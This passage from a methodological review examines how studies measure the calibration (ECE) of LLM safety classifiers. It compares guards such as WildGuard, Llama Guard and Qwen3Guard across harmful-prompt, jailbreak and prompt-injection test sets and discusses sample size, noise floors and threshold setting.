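The ranking of the guards changes too. WildGuard had the lowest average for prompts, at 14.4%, but without the all-harmful sets the permissive Aegis guard is ahead, with 15.5% against WildGuard's 18.1%. If we also leave out the OpenAI Moderation set, WildGuard leads again. The choice of datasets therefore matters more than sampling error here, and we can't tell from the averages which guard is best calibrated for prompts.

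The finding that jailbreaks worsen calibration more for prompts than for responses may have the same flaw. The guards' ECEs were 35% to 69% on jailbreak prompts and 12% to 31% on the responses. HarmBench's prompts are designed to elicit harmful output, so if nearly all of them count as harmful, the ECEs on prompts mainly reflect how much harm the guards missed. Missing that much harm is a serious failure, but a calibrated guard could also do so.

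In the opposite case, almost every response is safe. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's responses to the same attacks, because GPT-4 clearly refused and the guards confidently classified the refusals as safe. These scores don't measure the guards' calibration on harder responses.

### Guards tested in 2026

Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, their model that compares how well each label explains a text. This was the lowest average among 13 guards across seven datasets. One dataset, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts. Without it, LLaDA-Guard's average falls to 7.7% and the model still ranks first, but Llama Guard 3 drops from second to fifth.

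WildGuard is then second, at 8.8%. If each of the six remaining datasets had 1,000 labels and the guards were about 90% accurate, chance could shift the difference between two averages by about 1 point, which is roughly LLaDA-Guard's lead. Lek and colleagues report no intervals and only one dataset size, 1,000 for SafeRLHF, so the lead is plausible but uncertain.

The 8.75% can't be reliably compared with the averages from 2024. Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 20.6% for WildGuard on the OpenAI Moderation set, while Liu and colleagues had measured 33.8%. For Llama Guard 3, the ECE was about half the earlier value on both the same set (7.1% instead of 13.9%) and ToxicChat (7.7% instead of 14.5%). These differences are much too large to be sampling error. They probably come from details such as the prompt template, how token probabilities were turned into scores, or the bins. An apparent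 improvement from one paper to the next could therefore just be due to a change of method.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an even lower ECE for ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images: 4.3%, or 1.5% after fitting a single temperature. Na doesn't state the test set's size or prevalence, the number of bins, or the data used to fit the temperature, and gives no interval.

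The paper's other figures help explain the 4.3% ECE. The guard's average confidence was 89.5% on text and 83.5% on images, while its accuracy was 84.7% and 79.9%. If these figures describe the same test examples, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.3 points overall, which matches the ECE. In that case, almost all of the calibration error is overconfidence, which temperature scaling can correct.

The 1.5% is harder to interpret. With 15 bins and evenly spread confidences, a perfectly calibrated guard would have an average ECE of 1.5% on about 3,500 labels, so the remaining error could be mostly noise. If Na fitted the temperature on the test examples, the result is too favorable.

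Na compares ResponseGuard with a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Na doesn't report this guard's ECE, but with scores this extreme, the ECE must be close to the error rate. The scores also give an operator almost no choice of threshold. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of safe content, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

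### A study with confidence intervals

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, give the test size, prevalence and a 95% bootstrap interval for every ECE. They also measure the probability of harm directly rather than confidence in the verdict. Some of the models they test return a decision score instead of text, including OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna decisions endpoint and Jev, whose developer, Typesafe AI, advertises well-calibrated probabilities.

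| Model | WildGuardMix (850 prompts, 44% harmful) | Aegis (579 prompts, 67% harmful) | Prompt injection (1,050 prompts, 50% attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.5% (6.8% to 10.6%) | 27.7% (24.4% to 30.9%) | 47.4% (44.7% to 50.2%) |
| GPT-6-Luna | 10.3% (8.4% to 12.5%) | 29.7% (26.4% to 33.4%) | 26.2% (24.1% to 28.5%) |
| Jev | 3.4% (2.8% to 5.6%) | 18.3% (15.4% to 21.1%) | 18.5% (16.6% to 20.5%) |

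The differences between datasets are far larger than the intervals. Qwen3Guard's result on prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input) is the most extreme. The model ranked attacks above harmless prompts 97% of the time but gave nearly all the attacks low scores.

The intervals are less reliable when the ECE is small. A simple logistic regression had an ECE of 3.7% on Aegis, with an interval from 3.3% to 6.9%. The estimate is near the bottom of its interval, as we would expect when the bootstrap adds noise a second time. The published Brier score gives a way to check how much of the ECE could be noise. For a calibrated classifier, the Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), so with M bins and N labels the noise floor is at most about

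0.8 × √(M × Brier score / N).

With ten bins, 579 labels and a Brier score of 0.096, the calibration error expected from sampling noise alone is 3.2%. Nearly all of the measured error could be noise, even though its confidence interval excludes zero.

Messoudi and Mansar also tested whether the scores could be used to set thresholds. They set limits on the share of harmful items among those a model lets through, and used each limit as the score threshold, which would keep the share within the limit if the scores were calibrated. Across their safety and document-filtering tasks, the harmful share exceeded the limit in 42% of cases, by as much as 73 percentage points. When they instead used labeled data to choose thresholds with a statistical guarantee, the share exceeded the limit in 7.8% of cases, but they often found no threshold that met the guarantee.

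*ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk early in a response and compares the prediction with a target built from 16 sampled continuations. A proportion estimated from 16 samples has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. This noise largely averages out in an ECE bin with many responses, but it makes the target for any single response imprecise. A low ECE here would support a claim about what the model is likely to write next, rather than about the harmfulness of a finished message.

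### What the studies report about their tests

The table compares the information each study gives about its calibration results for safety classifiers.

| Study | Labels per test set | Share harmful | Bins | Scale | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100 to 2,853 in the main sets | 13% to 100% | 15 | Confidence | No |
| Lek and colleagues | 1,000 for one set, others not stated | 0% for one set, others not stated | Not stated | Confidence | No |
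| Hu | About 200 | About 50% | 10 | Confidence | Only for general-purpose models |
| Na | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Confidence | No |
| Messoudi and Mansar | 250 to 1,050 | 44% to 67% | 10 | Probability of harm | Yes |

For general-purpose language models, Hu pools the seven benchmarks, which gives about 1,400 items and intervals of about 2 to 3 points either way. For the four dedicated guards, Hu instead averages the ECEs of separate benchmarks with about 200 items each. With ten bins, the noise floor for each benchmark is about 2% for a saturated guard and 5% for one with evenly spread confidences, and averaging doesn't remove this bias. The guards' averages range from 7.6% for Aegis to 17.8% for ShieldGemma, so noise could account for a large part of Aegis's average.

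Hu checks the sample size by drawing smaller samples from the same items. With 150 items per benchmark, the ranking of five general-purpose models by ECE has an average correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. But each sample contains three quarters of the full set, so the rankings were bound to agree to some extent. Dropping the Aegis benchmark lowers the correlation to 0.70. The ECE values can also be inaccurate even when the ranking is stable, because noise can raise all of them together.

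Hu applied temperature scaling, fitting one temperature per model on half of the pooled items and measuring ECE on the other half. For five of the six general-purpose models, ECE fell from 12.5–19.8% to 3.5–5.1%. The improvement is far too large to be noise, but the remaining error may be noise, since a perfectly calibrated model would still have a measured ECE of about 2.7% with about 700 test items and evenly spread confidences.

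None of these results shows that a guard is calibrated on ordinary traffic. Among the sets with both classes and known counts, ToxicChat has the lowest share of harmful prompts, at 13%. If a guard were perfectly calibrated on ToxicChat and only the prevalence changed, to 1%, then under the correction for an enriched sample, 38% of messages scored 0.9 would be harmful. Some benchmarks also contain many prompts from the same template or attack method, so their noise floors may be too low.

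Researchers can answer some of these questions without new labels if a study publishes the score and label of every test item. Hu has released item-level verdicts and confidences for all ten moderators in the main comparison. A verdict and its confidence together determine the probability of harm, so anyone can recalculate the ECE on that scale, add intervals, or test whether a guard's low ECE is distinguishable from noise.
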